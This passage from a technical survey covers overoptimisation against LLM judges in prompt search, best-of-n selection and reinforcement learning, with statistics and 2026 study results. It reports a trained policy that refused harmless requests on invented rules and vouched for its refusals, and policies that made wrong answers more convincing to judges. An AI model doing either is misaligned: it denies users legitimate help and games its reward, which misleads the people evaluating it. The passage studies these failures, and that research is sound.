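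If a held-out judge's scores diverge from those of the judge used in the search, that is strong evidence of exploitation, but agreement is only weak evidence against it. An experimenter who can collect only a few hundred human ratings should therefore use most of them on checkpoints where both judges' scores have risen.

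## How is exploitation of the judge told apart from lucky selection?

When a judge's scores are noisy, the winning prompt usually scores above its true quality, even if the search hasn't exploited any bias in the judge. Suppose an unbiased judge scores 100 equally good prompts on 50 items each, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 per item. Each prompt's average then has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.07. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt's score is about 0.18 too high from lucky selection alone.

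This is selection inflation, which statisticians call the winner's curse or, as in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), the optimizer's curse. It comes from using the same scores to choose a winner and to report how good it is. Prompt search never changes the model's weights, so the model can't memorise the items. But *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that researchers still need separate data for the final estimate, because choosing the prompt biases its score.

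Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, cover the case where the prompts do differ. If true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ across candidates and each candidate's average has an independent error of size $e$, the expected inflation of the best of $K$ is

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100). With $s=0$ this gives the 0.18 above. If the true differences are as large as the noise, the winner scores 0.25 above average, and half of that is real.

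A search that accepts any rewrite with a higher score also accepts some harmful ones. A rewrite that is worse than the current prompt by one standard error of the comparison still has a 16% chance of scoring higher. When it does, the log records an average gain of about half a standard error, although quality has dropped by a full standard error. Hu and Tang prove that if every proposal is equally harmful and each round uses fresh items, quality drifts down while every accepted edit records a gain. The sum of the recorded gains would then rise while the gold score fell, which is the pattern of overoptimisation, even though the judge has no bias.

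### How much luck small-budget searches pick up

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. The scorer checked answers against a key, so there was no LLM judge to exploit. When the search used 16 items, the final prompt's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the current prompt, so the search had many chances to accept a rewrite that scored well by luck.

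Established optimisers have the same problem. With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gain by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) reported that its optimised prompts often scored 5 to 20% higher in training than in testing, and argued that this does less harm when all candidates overfit to a similar extent. This is reasonable for choosing between prompts, but the winner's training score still overstates its quality.

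*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* measured the noise directly by scoring the initial prompt on 16 rows of data, the first step of its method, BudgetAPO. The standard deviation per row averaged 0.48 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and 0.23 on StackEval, where a reply's score is the fraction of its instructions that it satisfies. Ten SuperGPQA rows therefore give a standard error of about 15 points. BudgetAPO aims for a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 23 rows on SuperGPQA. Using more rows means fewer attempts, since 250 calls are enough for 11 rounds of two candidates at 10 rows each but only 4 rounds at 25.

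The paper prints four of its runs prompt by prompt, with the scores below in per cent. All four tasks have programmatic scorers.

| Task | Search rows, start to finish | Held-out rows, start to finish | Gain overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions on several passages) | 46.9 to 71.4 | 50.6 to 68.9 | 6.2 |
| CollIE (writing under exact constraints) | 56.5 to 82.6 | 67.5 to 76.5 | 17.1 |
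| StackEval | 75.8 to 82.0 | 77.4 to 78.3 | 5.3 |
| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | 66.7 to 76.2 | 77.3 to 79.3 | 7.5 |

Every prompt improved on held-out rows, but by less than the search recorded. The MBPP+ run shows why the starting prompt needs rescoring too. Its final prompt did slightly worse on the search rows than on held-out rows, so rescoring only the final prompt would reveal no inflation. But the starting prompt had scored 10.6 points too low on the search rows, which inflated the gain. The starting score was too low in all four runs. This may not be chance, because a search can more easily beat a prompt whose first score was unluckily low.

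In the StackEval run, the second accepted prompt was a word-for-word copy of the first. The text scored 76.6% and then 82.0% on the same ten rows because the model's replies varied, so BudgetAPO accepted the copy as an improvement.

Selecting on so few rows still helped. Across 34 combinations of model and task, the median rank correlation between a prompt's search score and its held-out score was 0.20, yet the chosen prompt typically beat the average candidate by 1.7 points on held-out rows. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) found that a few items are enough to identify bad prompts, but that telling good ones apart takes many more. Luck therefore probably accounts for more of each accepted gain late in a search, when most of the bad candidates have been eliminated.

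An experimenter can use the search log to estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) took the score differences between a candidate and the baseline on each task, subtracted their mean to remove any true improvement, and flipped their signs at random to simulate new candidates. It then kept the best candidate from each of 20,000 simulated batches. For GEPA on HotpotQA, with nine candidates and 100 items, luck alone produced a median gain of 2.6 points and exceeded 4.6 points in 5% of simulations. A recorded gain of 4 points would therefore be weak evidence that the prompt had improved, even as measured by the judge's scores.

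### Three scores for each winner

Scoring the winner on fresh items removes luck but not exploitation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that an optimiser can also exploit a model's systematic errors in rarely seen cases. To separate luck, exploitation and real improvement, we therefore need three scores for the winner: the judge's score on the search items, the same judge's score on fresh items, and a gold score on fresh items.

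In this example, the baseline scores 6.0 under all three conditions.

| Score | Value | Drop from the row above | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, search items | 7.5 | | |
| Judge, fresh items | 7.2 | 0.3 | Selection inflation |
| Gold, fresh items | 6.3 | 0.9 | Judge-specific gain |
| Baseline | 6.0 | 0.3 | Real gain |

The search reports an improvement of 1.5 points, and a fifth of it is real.

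The baseline rarely scores the same under all three conditions. If the judge had given it 6.5 while its gold score was 6.0, the judge's gain on fresh items would be 0.7 and the gold gain 0.3. The judge-specific gain would then be 0.4, because Wahi subtracts the baseline gap, which removes the half point of disagreement that existed before the search.

The first drop can also include overfitting, such as when the prompt is full of hints about the search items. To separate overfitting from luck in the replies or the judging, the experimenter can rescore the winning prompt on the search items with new replies and new verdicts. Any drop at that stage comes from luck. A further drop on fresh items means the prompt suited the search items in particular, either by chance or because it contains hints. Reading the prompt may show which.

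The second drop is only as trustworthy as the gold standard, and it will be too small if the gold standard shares the judge's errors.

Harmful edits can be mistaken for exploitation of the judge because they lower the gold score. If the judge's score on fresh items falls too, the search has either overfitted its items or accepted harmful edits that scored well by chance, and better sampling would help more than a better judge.

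### Common units

The judge-specific gain is a difference between two scorers, so a point must mean the same on both, and a shared range doesn't guarantee that. In Landesberg's best-of-four data, both scores ran from 0 to 1, but among replies to the same prompt, the judge's score rose by only 0.18 for each one-point increase in the reference label. Subtracting one raw score from the other would therefore make a real improvement look as if the judge had undervalued it.

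A common alternative is to divide each scorer's change by the standard deviation of its scores on baseline outputs. This works badly when one scorer is much noisier than the other, because noise increases the standard deviation. With the agreement of 0.264 found among conference reviewers, single ratings have almost twice the standard deviation of the underlying quality. A real gain of 0.5 standard deviations of quality would then appear as 0.26 on the human scale and closer to 0.5 on the scale of a less noisy judge, and the difference could be mistaken for exploitation.

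Two independent ratings per output solve this, at least when the judge's errors are unrelated to quality. If $S$ is the judge's score and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are two raters' scores for the same baseline output, the number of judge points that correspond to one gold point is

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y_1)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)}.$$

The raters' independent errors drop out of both covariances. If the covariances are 0.6 and 0.4, then $a$ is 1.5, and a rise of 1.2 judge points corresponds to 0.8 gold points. The outputs should include several replies per item, and the covariances should be computed within items. Otherwise $a$ will mostly reflect how the two scorers respond to easy and hard items.

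### What to repeat

Testing on fresh items does not remove every source of chance. The model may write a better or worse reply to the same item next time, as the duplicated StackEval prompt showed, and the judge may give a different verdict on the same reply. The final measurement therefore needs new generations and new judge calls for both the baseline and the winner.

Whole searches need repeating too. Three BudgetAPO runs on HotpotQA with Qwen-3.5-27B had test scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, although the median standard deviation across all combinations of model, task and method was 1.6 points. More test data can't reduce this variation between runs. Enlarging four test sets from 200 rows to between 731 and 1,000 reduced the typical standard error of a comparison between two prompts from 2.13 to 1.01 points, but each search still had only three runs.

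Points along one run aren't independent, because each prompt descends from the one before. One bad edit can lower the gold score at every later checkpoint, so twenty low points in a row may record a single accident. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs. (Landesberg resamples whole prompts for a similar reason, since replies to one prompt tend to be good or bad together.)

Items are no longer fresh once they influence a decision, such as which checkpoint to report. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and current prompts on items that the search never uses. With 64 such items, the reported gain was right on average, but a single estimate was off by about 6 points.

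### How many ratings

To detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations between two checkpoints, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the number of ratings needed at each checkpoint is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.2^2}=392.$$

This assumes different items at each checkpoint. Using the same items at both makes the comparison more precise, because hard items lower both averages. If an item's two ratings have a correlation of $\rho$, the requirement falls to $392(1-\rho)$ items. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in reference labels lay between prompts. A correlation of about that size would cut the requirement to 75 items.

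Human ratings won't usually allow such a saving. If different people rate the two outputs and agree no better than the conference reviewers, $\rho$ can hardly exceed 0.264, and the experiment needs about 290 items. The 392 ratings are enough to detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations of the *ratings*, but detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations of underlying quality would take nearly 1,500 unpaired ratings per checkpoint from the same reviewers.

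All of this shows only whether one run got worse. A claim about the search method depends on how much runs differ. If the average fall is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, detecting it with the same power takes at least 18 runs, even with perfect gold scores.

### Making a few gold labels go further

Judge scores are cheap enough to collect for thousands of outputs, and a small set of gold labels can correct them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a function $f$ that converts a judge score $S$ into the expected gold score $Y$, with the restriction that $f$ never falls as $S$ rises. A version of the method also takes account of reply length, since judges often favour long replies. With $n$ judge scores and gold labels for a random $m$ of those outputs, the estimate of average gold is

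$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(Y_i-f(S_i)\big).$$

The first term uses every output. The second term corrects the average error of $f$. For each labelled output, it must use a version of $f$ fitted without that output.

The better the judge predicts gold, the fewer gold labels are needed. With 2,000 judge scores and a correlation of 0.8 between judge and gold, 100 gold labels give about the same precision as 255 gold labels alone. With a correlation of 0.47, they give about the precision of 127. A held-out judge may be a better choice here, because the search could have weakened the link between its own judge's scores and quality.

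Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five systems' replies to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the cost, supplied the gold labels. Nominal 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true average. With calibration and the correction term, about 95% of the intervals did.

They also tested whether a calibration fitted on one system works on another, by checking whether the average of $Y-f(S)$ is zero. The calibration from the base system, a Llama model, passed for a rerun of the same system, for a larger model and for a changed system prompt. It failed for a system that wrote deliberately unhelpful replies, overrating them by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

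A search changes its outputs at every step, so each level of search pressure needs its own gold labels and correction. If the search finds replies that the judge overrates, the old calibration will overrate them too. If scores rise above the range of the labelled data, the calibration curve $f$ goes flat and gives all higher scores the same estimate.

Real improvement can also break the calibration. Suppose quality and judge noise have equal variances, so $f$ counts each extra judge point as half a gold point. A prompt that improves every reply by one point then raises the calibrated score by only half a point. Landesberg and Narayan saw a related bias with pairwise preferences. Their estimates were off by 0.14 when one side won 30% of the calibration comparisons but about half of the test comparisons. Exploitation and real improvement push the error in opposite directions, so the two errors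 can cancel. The calibration then passes the test, and the average gold estimate is right, even though the search has exploited the judge.

The suggested sample for each check is 50 to 200 labels. If $Y-f(S)$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, a check with 100 labels can reliably detect an average shift of about 0.06. That is more than enough to detect the shift in the unhelpful system, but may not be enough to detect a slow drift between checkpoints. None of the five systems came from a search against the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how large that drift would be.

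### Testing for a peak

The highest point on a noisy gold curve is partly luck, so the experimenter should choose the two budgets to compare before seeing the gold scores, for example by using pilot runs to settle on 16 and 256 candidates. The experimenter can instead locate the peak with half of the runs and measure the fall with the other half.

Curve fitting needs the same caution. The best-of-n formula from the reward-model experiments, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, has a peak whenever both coefficients are positive, even if the data have none. In the invented search whose gold score levelled off, the scores were 50, 56, 60, 61 and 61 at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates. If the formula is fitted to the gains over the one-candidate score as if they came from best-of-n, the curve peaks at about 412 candidates and then declines, although there are no data beyond 256.

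A fair test also fits a curve that levels off, such as $A(1-e^{-d/c})$, and compares how well it and the declining curve predict the gold scores of runs left out of the fit. The experimenter can then simulate many datasets from the levelling-off curve, with realistic noise between runs, and count how often the declining curve predicts better by at least the margin seen in the real data. If that happens often, the data don't establish a peak.

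Failing to detect a fall doesn't show that there wasn't one. The experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a fall that large. For example, the threshold might be 0.2 standard deviations. With 392 unpaired ratings per checkpoint, the 95% interval extends 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

| Estimated change in gold, 16 to 256 candidates | 95% interval | Conclusion |
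|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.44 to −0.16 | Gold fell |
| −0.10 | −0.24 to 0.04 | Undecided |
| 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.18 | No fall large enough to matter |

The first result counts as overoptimisation only if the judge's score on fresh items rose over the same stretch. Only the third result supports a claim of "no overoptimisation", and only between those two budgets. To extend the claim from one run to the search method, the interval must also include variation between runs.

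## Does an LLM judge produce the same curve when it trains a model or picks among samples?

The reward models in the earlier experiments output only a number, whereas an LLM judge writes its verdict as text and can reason first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges as rewards, keeping the synthetic-gold design but replacing the reward models with LLM judges. The gold scores came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It graded about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the grades.

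Some of these judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) graded immediately. Others (1.7 to 8 billion) reasoned first, and had been trained to imitate the gold model's written reasoning as well as its grades. The judges then supplied the reward for training three chat models (4 to 8 billion parameters) for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. Both the training judge and the gold model scored checkpoints on held-out prompts, so the experiment yields full curves of both scores over training.

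Training against the non-reasoning judges produced a Goodhart curve. The training judge's score rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested.

With the smallest reasoning judge, the gold score had a higher peak and a milder fall. With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, it never turned down, but rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

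### When the exploit also works on the gold judge

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused a harmless request on the basis of invented rules and added text that vouched for the refusal. The gold model gave such refusals high grades, and several attempts to warn it in its instructions made no difference.

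GPT-4.1 did no better as the judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't score as high there.

So the gold curve rose even as outputs stopped doing the task. This can happen when a held-out judge overrates the exploit, as in the earlier three-output example, where the judge's scores rose steadily. Liu and colleagues inspected outputs by hand but didn't rate every checkpoint, so it is unclear when real quality began to fall.

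The judges' agreement with the gold model on ordinary responses did not indicate that they would diverge from it. In the table below, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, given checklists written by the gold model | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold model's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |
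| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold model's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.1 | Falls |

The gold score rose only under judges that had imitated the gold model's reasoning. Imitation may pass the gold model's blind spots on to the small judge, so an exploit that works on the judge also works on the gold model. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but if it's true, the gold score rose because the gold model was too closely related to the judge.

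Most developers prompt a judge without training it on grades. The closest case here is an unmodified Qwen3-4B used as a reasoning judge. The scores it gave rose quickly, while the gold score improved only a little.

### A prompted judge and an answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used school maths problems with known answers, so the gold score did not depend on a fallible judge. The proxy was a reference-free judge, which is given the problem and the proposed answer but not the answer key. In self-play training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them itself, and learned to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to overrate.

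On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Accuracy also stayed flat in five-iteration runs evaluated on a smaller test set, where the judge accepted about 90% of answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's scores didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so rewarding accepted answers caused the inflation.

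The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the judge accepted 91% of them, up from 65%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models.

| Judge that took no part in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

If Zhou had used any of these as the gold standard, the gold curve would have risen by roughly 5 to 15 points, calculated from the acceptance rates and accuracy. Training against three model families and rewarding only answers that all three accepted didn't help. The trio's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which was outside the trio, rose from 56% to 85%.

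With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two, so a single run could have shown either inflation or no inflation.

The gap also depends on how many answers are wrong. Because the judge can accept at most 100% of answers, the gap can't exceed the policy's error rate. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 83.6% and the final gap was only 8.6 points. A small gap on a task the model already does well is weak evidence that the judge is robust.

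### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tested the same judge, Qwen3-4B, with two different instructions. It accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that self-play had produced when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The judge could see the proposed answer in both cases.

Under the second rule, the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the one the judge wrote down, so a wrong answer passes only when the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge's answer is independent of the proposed one, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. A rate of 71.9% therefore suggests that seeing the proposed answer influenced the judge.

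Zhou attributes the whole improvement to committing first. But the second rule also replaces a judgement of correctness with a check for matching answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

The rule also requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a test on programming problems, the rule cut the proxy–gold gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The rule has no obvious equivalent for essays, where two good answers need not match.

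Zhou also trained a policy on a stricter version, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the proposed answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward was therefore much harder to exploit, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

### Reinforcement learning against a frozen judge

In self-play, the judge and the policy start as the same model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept them separate. Wang used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on the same kind of maths problem, against fixed judges that saw no reference answers. The 12 combinations of policy and judge used judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang measured the gold score, accuracy on 200 held-out problems, at regular intervals over 150 to 250 training steps. Five of the combinations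 show the range of results.

| Policy | Judge | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Largest gain in accuracy along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo 1B | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% | None |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% | 1.5 points |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% | None |
| 1.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% | 3.7 points |
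| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% | 3.4 points |

No combination gained more than 4 points on average, which is about the size of the sampling error. The gold score therefore never clearly rises before it falls, so Wang doesn't call this overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense. Several combinations do qualify under the definition used here, which requires only that the proxy rises while gold falls.

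The judges only partly explain the missing initial rise. When Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so training with the judges had missed a possible improvement. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with this perfect reward, so its curve could hardly have risen at first under any judge.

The curve's shape also depends on the decoding method. The accuracies above are for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. During training, the policy instead sampled its answers at random, and their accuracy rose early and then fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, for example, it rose from 22% to 44% before falling.

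Wang checked four of the combinations at step 50 and found that the rise was mostly sharpening, in which random samples become more like the model's greedy answer. In one, sampled accuracy had risen by 13 points and greedy accuracy by less than 1. Sharpening helps only when answers are sampled, so the same run can show a Goodhart curve under sampling and a plain decline under greedy decoding. A study should therefore fix its decoding method before measuring gold.

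### What predicts exploitation

To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang used

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0},$$

where $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $f_0$ is that share before training. The value is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. Over steps 101 to 150, it averaged between 0.37 and 0.99, depending on the combination.

The best-supported predictor of late $h$ was how well the judge separated right from wrong answers before training, measured as the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The rank correlation between this probability and late $h$ was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the difference in ability between judge and policy, the correlation was −0.30 and the interval included zero. Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations with only 12 combinations, which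 share judges and policies. Judge size alone predicted late $h$ poorly across model families. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters training the smaller policy, late $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, where agreement with gold predicted little. But Wang tested each judge on answers from the policy it was about to train, whereas Liu and colleagues used other models' responses. Wang also used an answer key as the gold standard, which a persuasive answer can't influence.

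Predicting which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit requires information about the policy as well as the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used judges that compare an answer with a reference answer, and 14 known kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product exposure. Each training step drew 256 answers, so a kind that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about two. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

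Exploitation took hold in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six and was the policy's most frequent exploit in only two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of exploits for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct every time. The judge's acceptance rate alone was almost as good as exposure at predicting which exploits would take hold at all.

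The original policy produced only 19 of these exploits in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its training data. Three matched runs without the added exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps. At the original rate, best-of-n would need about 6,400 draws for an even chance of including one. The experiment therefore shows which of the available exploits comes to dominate, but provides little evidence about how often ordinary training discovers one. It measures the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted and of a known kind, as checked by a hidden rule-based program, so it tracks the spread of an exploit rather than a drop in average quality.

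Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of seven other answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the eight, each accepted answer pushes the policy with a strength of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This value is 1.9 at $q=0.20$ and 0.7 at $q=0.64$. An accepted exploit counts for more on a hard problem because few other answers earn a reward. Best-of-n could show a similar effect when the judge only accepts or rejects, since an exploit competes with fewer accepted answers on a hard problem.

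### Selection with accept-or-reject verdicts

Zhou also tested best-of-n without training. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself, with hidden unit tests as gold. Between n = 1 and n = 16, the share of selected programs that the judge accepted rose from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 27% to 29%.

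This design can't produce a Goodhart curve on any single problem. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the programs, and that accepted and rejected programs pass the tests with probabilities $c_1$ and $c_0$. The expected gold score of best-of-n is then

$$c_1-(c_1-c_0)(1-a)^n,$$

which moves steadily from the average program towards the average accepted one. Once a batch contains an accepted program, further samples have no effect, because the judge has no way to mark one accepted program as better than another. A judge with a finer scale could keep selecting for ever more overrated programs, so the flat result doesn't rule out a decline under such a judge.

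The raw gap also depends heavily on the judge's prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 1,920 programs, the gap at n = 16 was −0.11 with a strict prompt and 0.72 with a lenient one.

The small gain from selection is harder to explain. In a separate audit of programs for these problems, the same judge accepted 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. If those rates held among programs for a single problem, about 46% of accepted programs would pass the tests. Selection probably fell short of that because the judge mostly distinguishes problems the model can solve from problems it can't, which doesn't help in choosing among programs for the same problem.

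### Ranking answers to one prompt

The same effect accounts for most of the overall correlation of 0.47 between judge and labels in Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data. The variance shares given earlier split that correlation into a part between prompts and a part within them:

$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}.$$

With $r_{\text{within}}=0.27$, the second term is only 0.06. A judge whose scores tracked differences between prompts equally well, but which ranked the replies to each prompt at random, would still have an overall correlation of 0.41. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation could hardly tell the two judges apart.

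The ties in 67% of pairs weakened the selection further. The judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. For 99% of prompts, at least two replies shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random. The judge picked the best of four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

When asked to directly compare pairs of replies that it had scored equally but that had different labels, GPT-5 chose the better reply 78.5% of the time. Direct comparison raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%, but this somewhat overstates the improvement because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply. Stricter tests at best-of-four didn't always show an improvement.

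Landesberg argues that coarse scoring isn't the whole problem, because rounding the scores to 20 levels changed almost nothing. But the original scores already had only about 20 values, so this test couldn't have shown much. The data also cover only n = 2 and n = 4, on different samples, so they can't show a curve.

### Does a more accurate judge give better results?

Ties also matter in training, because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions. A judge scored each answer against a checklist written for the question. It marked each item true or false in one version and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other.

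With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Yet ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because ratings tied less often. Most of the differences were small, though, and some were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

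Policies usually did best when the judge gave its verdict before its written critique, especially with a weaker judge. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning before the verdict led to higher gold scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a poor critique first can lead the judge to a wrong verdict. That would also fit Zhou's result, since a judge's own solution is less likely to repeat errors from the answer it is checking.

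Zhang and colleagues also used judges to guide generation without training. Best-of-n, judge-guided revision and beam search all improved the answers, by different amounts. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the ones the judge scores highest, so the scores have to predict how good the finished answers will be. A gain over unguided answers shows that some selection was better than none, but the gold score could already have peaked and started to fall.

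The final grader for the trained policies, gpt-oss-120b, never supplied their training reward. It was only partly independent of the two training judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, because the latter is a smaller model from its own family. All three scored answers against checklists, so their scores would miss any fault that the checklists left out. The final grader also gave high grades to pointless refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so people need to check even the results with the Qwen judge.

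### Why the curves differ

The table gives the gold result for each experiment, with the proxy score rising in every full curve.

| Experiment | Proxy | Gold | Range of pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, non-reasoning judges | Qwen3 judges trained on gold grades | gpt-oss-120b | Up to 1,200 training steps | Full curve: peaks and falls |
| Liu and colleagues, larger reasoning judges | Qwen3 judges that imitated gold reasoning | gpt-oss-120b | Up to 1,200 training steps | Full curve: rises, but the exploit also works on gold |
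| Zhou, self-play | The policy's own starting model | Answer key | Up to 5 iterations | Full curve: flat |
| Zhou, selection | Qwen3-1.7B | Unit tests | n = 1 to 16 | Gap at each end: gold almost unchanged |
| Wang | Prompted judges, 0.6B to 8B | Answer key | 150 to 250 training steps | Full curve: flat or falling under greedy decoding |
| Lyu and colleagues | Judges that see a reference answer | Rule-based checker | 300 training steps | Curve of exploit share, not average gold |
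| Landesberg | GPT-5 | Stored reference labels | n = 4, and n = 2 separately | Levels only |
| Zhang and colleagues, training | Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | End of training | Levels only |

The gold score rises and then falls most clearly when the judge is trained on the gold model's grades, the design most like the reward-model experiments. With prompted judges and an answer key, the initial rise is missing or too small to detect. The difference may be due to how common the judge's errors were at the start. Before any training, Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers, and Wang's accepted between 16% and 56%. A policy could raise its score against these judges immediately by making ordinary mistakes look more convincing. Judges trained on gold grades probably made fewer errors on ordinary outputs, so the policy would make real improvements before it began exploiting the errors.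 The experiments also differ in task, model and training method, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Wang's control, which used correct answers as the reward, is worth copying in experiments on prompt and program search. Running the same search against the gold score shows how much improvement was available. Without this control, a flat gold curve could mean either that the judge's scores led the search away from better candidates or that there were none to find.

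## What happens when a judge's feedback drives repeated revision of one text?

In best-of-n, the judge only ranks finished candidates. In revision, the judge scores a draft and also writes criticism of it, and an editor, usually another language model, rewrites the draft in response. The new draft then goes back to the judge. If $y_t$ is the draft after $t$ rounds, $c_t$ is the judge's feedback on it and $E$ is the editor, then

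$$y_{t+1}=E(y_t,c_t).$$

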